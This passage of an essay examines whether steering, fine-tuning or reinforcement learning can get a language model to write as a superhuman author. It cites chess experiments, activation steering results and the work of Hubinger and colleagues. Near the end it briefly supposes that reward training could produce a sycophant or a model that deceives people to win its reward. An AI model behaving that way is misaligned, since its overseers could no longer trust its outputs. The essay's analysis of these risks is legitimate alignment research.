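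OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in 2026 gives the critic some support, because nobody had to imagine a human author to get it. Human mathematicians in better conditions might still have found the proof, since no large team had ever spent five undisturbed years on the conjecture. But a developer that allowed its model to predict only humans would have needed the model to consider such a team plausible, and then to find the proof while writing as its members would.

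## Changing the model instead of the prompt

A prompt only supplies evidence, and the predictor determines how much weight it gets. A developer who can alter the model can also, for example, set its internal representation of the author, change what it treats as true, or train it on a goal other than prediction.

### Setting the author directly

When a barometer's needle falls, rain is more likely, because low pressure moves the needle and also brings rain. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of rain stays the same. Statisticians write the first case as p(rain | needle low) and the second as p(rain | do(needle low)). The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable directly, regardless of its usual causes.

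Typing a superhuman author's name above a text is like pushing the needle. The user wants to change the pressure, which in this case is the author that the model's internal state represents. If a user or developer could set that author to a*, the weighted average over possible authors would shrink to a single term:

p(x | c, do(a*)) = p(x | a*, c)

With the intervention, the prior and the odds against a genuine author no longer affect the prediction. In the earlier example, the prompt alone gave "Lemma" a probability of 2.03%. The intervention would raise this to 30%, the probability of "Lemma" if the author is genuine.

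An intervention could also avoid the hidden AI. Setting the author to a human researcher doesn't change the model's estimate of how likely hidden AIs are, whereas conditioning on a finished solution to alignment raises it. Wentworth drew this distinction, arguing that prompts can only condition and that asking about a safer world means modifying the model's internals. He knew of work that had edited models this way with decent results, but thought it was far from handling anything as complicated as a world where researchers solve alignment. Hubinger and colleagues would welcome tools for intervening in a model's understanding of the world, since a user could then remove other AIs from it, but they don't think their approach strictly needs such tools.

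The formula works only if the model can represent an author more capable than any in its corpus and estimate well what that author would write. If everything it has learned about superhuman authors comes from novels and hoaxes, setting the author to "superhuman" makes it certain that it is writing as the kind of genius found in those sources. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a predictor might infer that more capable people would exist under some condition and predict those people, though they see no reason for a model trained purely to imitate certain people to surpass them.

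### Shifting a chess player's skill

Chess is a good place to test this because ratings measure the strength of the players in the corpus. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the written moves of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The training data contained no ratings, but a simple classifier using the larger model's internal activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on a network with random weights.

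Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations should make it play as if the players were strong, whatever the moves so far suggest. The model played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. With a draw counted as half a win, the larger model scored 69.6% without the vector, 72.3% with it added, and 11.9% with it subtracted.

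The gain was much larger when every game started with 20 random moves. The skill vector then raised the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the model attributes the random opening to bad players and continues to play like them. His classifier supports this, as it labelled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. This is very similar to inferring an unimpressive author from a dubious heading, and in these chess games the skill vector partly overrode the inference.

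But the intervention only recovered skill the model already had. By the usual rating formula, a 72.3% score against a 1300-rated opponent implies a rating of about 1470, which is below the corpus average of 1690, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different pools of players. When Karvonen made the shift too large, the model produced illegal moves and random characters.

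In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's knowledge when it imitates a weak player. They used Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, including blunders. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. Classifiers trained on its activations could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, and this hardly varied with the rating. At the low setting, Maia-2 still represented the threat but predicted a move that didn't address it.

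They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move, using the best moves that Maia-2 finds at its highest setting. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Without any retraining, amplifying the internal features linked to the relevant concept raised it to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

At least in chess, this is good evidence for Yudkowsky's comparison of a predictor to an actress who is cleverer than her character. But the test contained only positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting, so the best possible result was to match its own strongest play. The retrained layers also didn't make it a better player in general, since a layer trained on one concept usually did worse than the original on positions that depended on another.

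*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) starts with a stronger network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Siu and Istead left the network unchanged and trained an attachment that adjusts its moves to fit a written description, including the player's rating. The play changes smoothly with the rating in the prompt. But the attachment learned from human games, and its tests measure agreement with human moves, so the prompt mostly brings the network's strength, which came from its earlier training, down to a human level.

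None of these interventions produced play above the best players in the corpus. Sampling at a temperature near zero has done so in a limited way, without changing the model's estimate of the author. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Sampled this way, the 1000 and 1300 models played at around 1500, but the 1500 model did not surpass its data.

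Zhang and colleagues explain that a low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among twenty bad moves, 3% on each. A model that samples moves in proportion to their popularity finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always takes the most popular move finds it every time. They also prove that, if each player contributes equally, sampling in proportion can never beat the best player in the data, because the model's score is then an average of the players' scores.

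The vote fails where most players make the same mistake, since the model will then make it every time. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Most people who write under a heading like "Proof of Goldbach's conjecture" are imitators, so a low temperature would only produce a more typical imitation.

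### Steering models that write prose

Researchers apply the same technique, called activation steering, to ordinary language models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at making a model write as a particular public figure, which requires knowledge about that person. The steered text was also less relevant, scoring 44.0 on average, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting, and more often repetitive or disjointed.

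Steering can even make a model lose knowledge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of making a Llama model more honest lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 16 points. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the original. These results are discouraging because a superhuman mathematician depends on knowledge far more than an honest or cheerful character does, although neither study tried to steer a model towards such a mathematician.

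In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found one reason why prompts often work better than steering. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate the effect of a prompt, and these outperformed existing steering methods.

If a heading from 2100 makes the model write as an imitator of a superhuman author, a vector trained to reproduce the heading's effect will do the same. Karvonen could build his skill vector because he could use ratings to identify games that strong players had really played. Nobody has genuine superhuman textbooks to average, and a researcher who averaged texts that claim superhuman authors would get a vector for making that claim.

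### Changing what the model believes

A developer could instead change the evidence the model uses without changing how it draws inferences, for example by filtering the training corpus. Hubinger and colleagues suggest such filtering as a way to change what the model treats as the present.

Deleting every statement that Goldbach's conjecture is unproved would remove one reason for the predictor to doubt the heading. But its main reason is that imitations usually follow such headings, so the developer would have to delete those too. The invented corpus had 9,990 imitations and 10 genuine documents. Removing 99% of the imitations would raise the genuine share from 0.1% to 9%, and removing 99.9% would raise it to 50%.

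A real corpus has no genuine documents from 2100, so a perfect filter would remove every document with that date. The predictor would then rely on how often people make false claims in general. To change that, the developer would have to remove novels, hoaxes and crank proofs on every subject, along with the reviews and arguments that mention them. The resulting model might treat any heading as true, but that wouldn't enable it to produce a proof, and it would have learned much less about people.

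The other way is to add text by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Hubinger and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can supply much more evidence than fits in a prompt, and they expect it to be mostly harmless when the new documents resemble the original training documents. A developer could have an AI write thousands of documents, such as news reports and lecture notes that mention a 2031 proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and fine-tune the model on them.

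It is uncertain how deeply such a belief would take hold. In the results from van Adrichem and colleagues described earlier, training easily changed the year that a model stated but barely changed the tenses that a small model used. It is evidently easier to train a model to assert a claim than to write as though the claim were true, and a claim about the date is far simpler than a claim that a problem has been solved.

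Even a deeply held belief that a proof exists would not enable the model to write it. The synthetic reports can contain only what their writer knew, so the model would learn from them that there is a proof but not how it goes. In the weighted average, the fine-tuning would raise p(genuine | c) but not improve p(x | genuine, c). Synthetic documents by another AI might also make the model more likely to predict AI authors, as training on its own outputs would.

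### Answering a prompt as if it were real

Because prompts are hard to disguise, Hubinger and colleagues hope for a model that recognises a prompt but still continues it as if the text had appeared in its corpus. The alternative is a model that recognises the prompt and predicts what the user will type next.

Ordinary training cannot distinguish between these two rules. Every text in the corpus was a document that somebody had collected, so both rules make the same predictions throughout training, and their predictions differ only once people start using the model. Which rule the model learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about these biases, but they find the first rule at least plausible, since a capable model should easily understand that someone is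 asking it a hypothetical question.

The hoped-for rule is more likely if the model has learned to predict only what a particular collection of web pages would contain, because it can then treat a prompt only as a hypothetical page. But some real pages are databases of prompts, so a developer would have to remove these from the corpus, or the user would have to add evidence that the text does not come from one.

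Text prediction assumes only that the page exists, so a predictor would still attribute a page dated 2100 to a novelist or a forger. Getting a model to also accept the page's claim for the sake of argument would require some other kind of training.

### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning is the main candidate. The model writes an answer, a person or a program gives the answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can depend on whether a proof is correct, regardless of its claimed author.

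Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, q(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward under q − β · KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the texts that the new model writes. It is large if the new model often writes things the old one thought improbable. The number β sets how much this costs. The best possible q is

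q(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and e^(r(x)/β) stands where the likelihood would be. Hubinger and colleagues credit the result to Korbak and others, and conclude that reinforcement learning with this penalty is a way of conditioning a predictor.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the original model's attempts at a theorem is a correct proof, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The trained model then succeeds 0.27% of the time with β = 1, 13% with β = 0.2, and 96% with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the trained model writes only correct proofs, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. A user could get the same proofs by sampling from the original and discarding the failures, so the training saves effort without adding any ability.

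Conditioning on a correct result is still much better than conditioning on a heading, because an imitator cannot fake a correct result. But this holds only if the reward measures what the user wants. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a reward for having a cat in the picture, which amounts to a clear condition, with a reward for pictures that people find beautiful. The second could lead a model to predict a more beautiful world, or a sycophant seeking the judge's approval. If people score alignment textbooks by how convincing they are, and the original model produces 49 convincing forgeries for every genuine textbook, training on that score leaves the genuine share at 2%.

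Without the penalty, the reward no longer determines how often the model produces each output. A model that always writes the same correct proof scores as well as one that writes every correct proof. Tuned models do tend to settle on a few successful patterns, which researchers call mode collapse, and Hubinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depart from ideal conditioning. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because developers who use no explicit penalty often stop training early or limit the size of each training step, and both keep the model close to where it began.

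Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model tuned on human feedback remains a predictor. Training could start from a prediction of a helpful person and then strip away everything except the part that works out how to get results. Or training might find a system that simply pursues the reward more easily than it finds a predictor with a complicated condition built in. In either case, the model would no longer just write as the likeliest author, and it might deceive people to get its reward. They suggest the penalty, or mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, as a safeguard.

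A related method, the decision transformer, brings the original problem back. This model learns to predict an answer's score before the answer itself, so a user can ask for a score and get an answer to match. Hubinger and colleagues like that the user can ask for exactly as much ability as the model has, but they warn that it is also easy to ask for a score far above any the model has seen. Such a request is much like a heading that claims a superhuman author, because the training data has no example of what should follow either.

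### Superhuman results as bad predictions

OpenAI has said it trains its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. It has not published how it trained the model behind its 2026 mathematical results, but rewards for correct answers very probably contributed a lot to the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture.

In the exchange about "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the objector had already called any such success a mistake in next-word prediction. For example, suppose that a corpus closed in 2025 and that 999 out of 1,000 of its texts announcing a disproof of the conjecture are wrong. A calibrated predictor's average penalty for predicting whether such a text is right or wrong is 0.008. A model that gives each text a 99% chance of being right averages 4.6, nearly 600 times as much. Training on prediction alone would push that model back towards predicting wrong disproofs.

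The argument about calibrated predictors still holds after the 2026 results, but it matters much less in practice because a user can now state a problem without naming a future author.

It is less clear how much ability the base model had to begin with. It may already have been able to find the disproof but not shown it because it was predicting ordinary mathematicians, much as Maia-2 plays below its full strength at low settings. Or it may have acquired the ability through practice on rewarded problems, as AlphaZero did without any human games. In that case, no heading, label or steering vector could have drawn the disproof from the base model, even if the model treated the claimed author as entirely real. Researchers with access to both models could test this by sampling many thousands of attempts from the base model, checking them by machine, and comparing its success rate with the trained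 model's. A low but measurable rate for the base model would suggest that training mostly brought out an existing ability.
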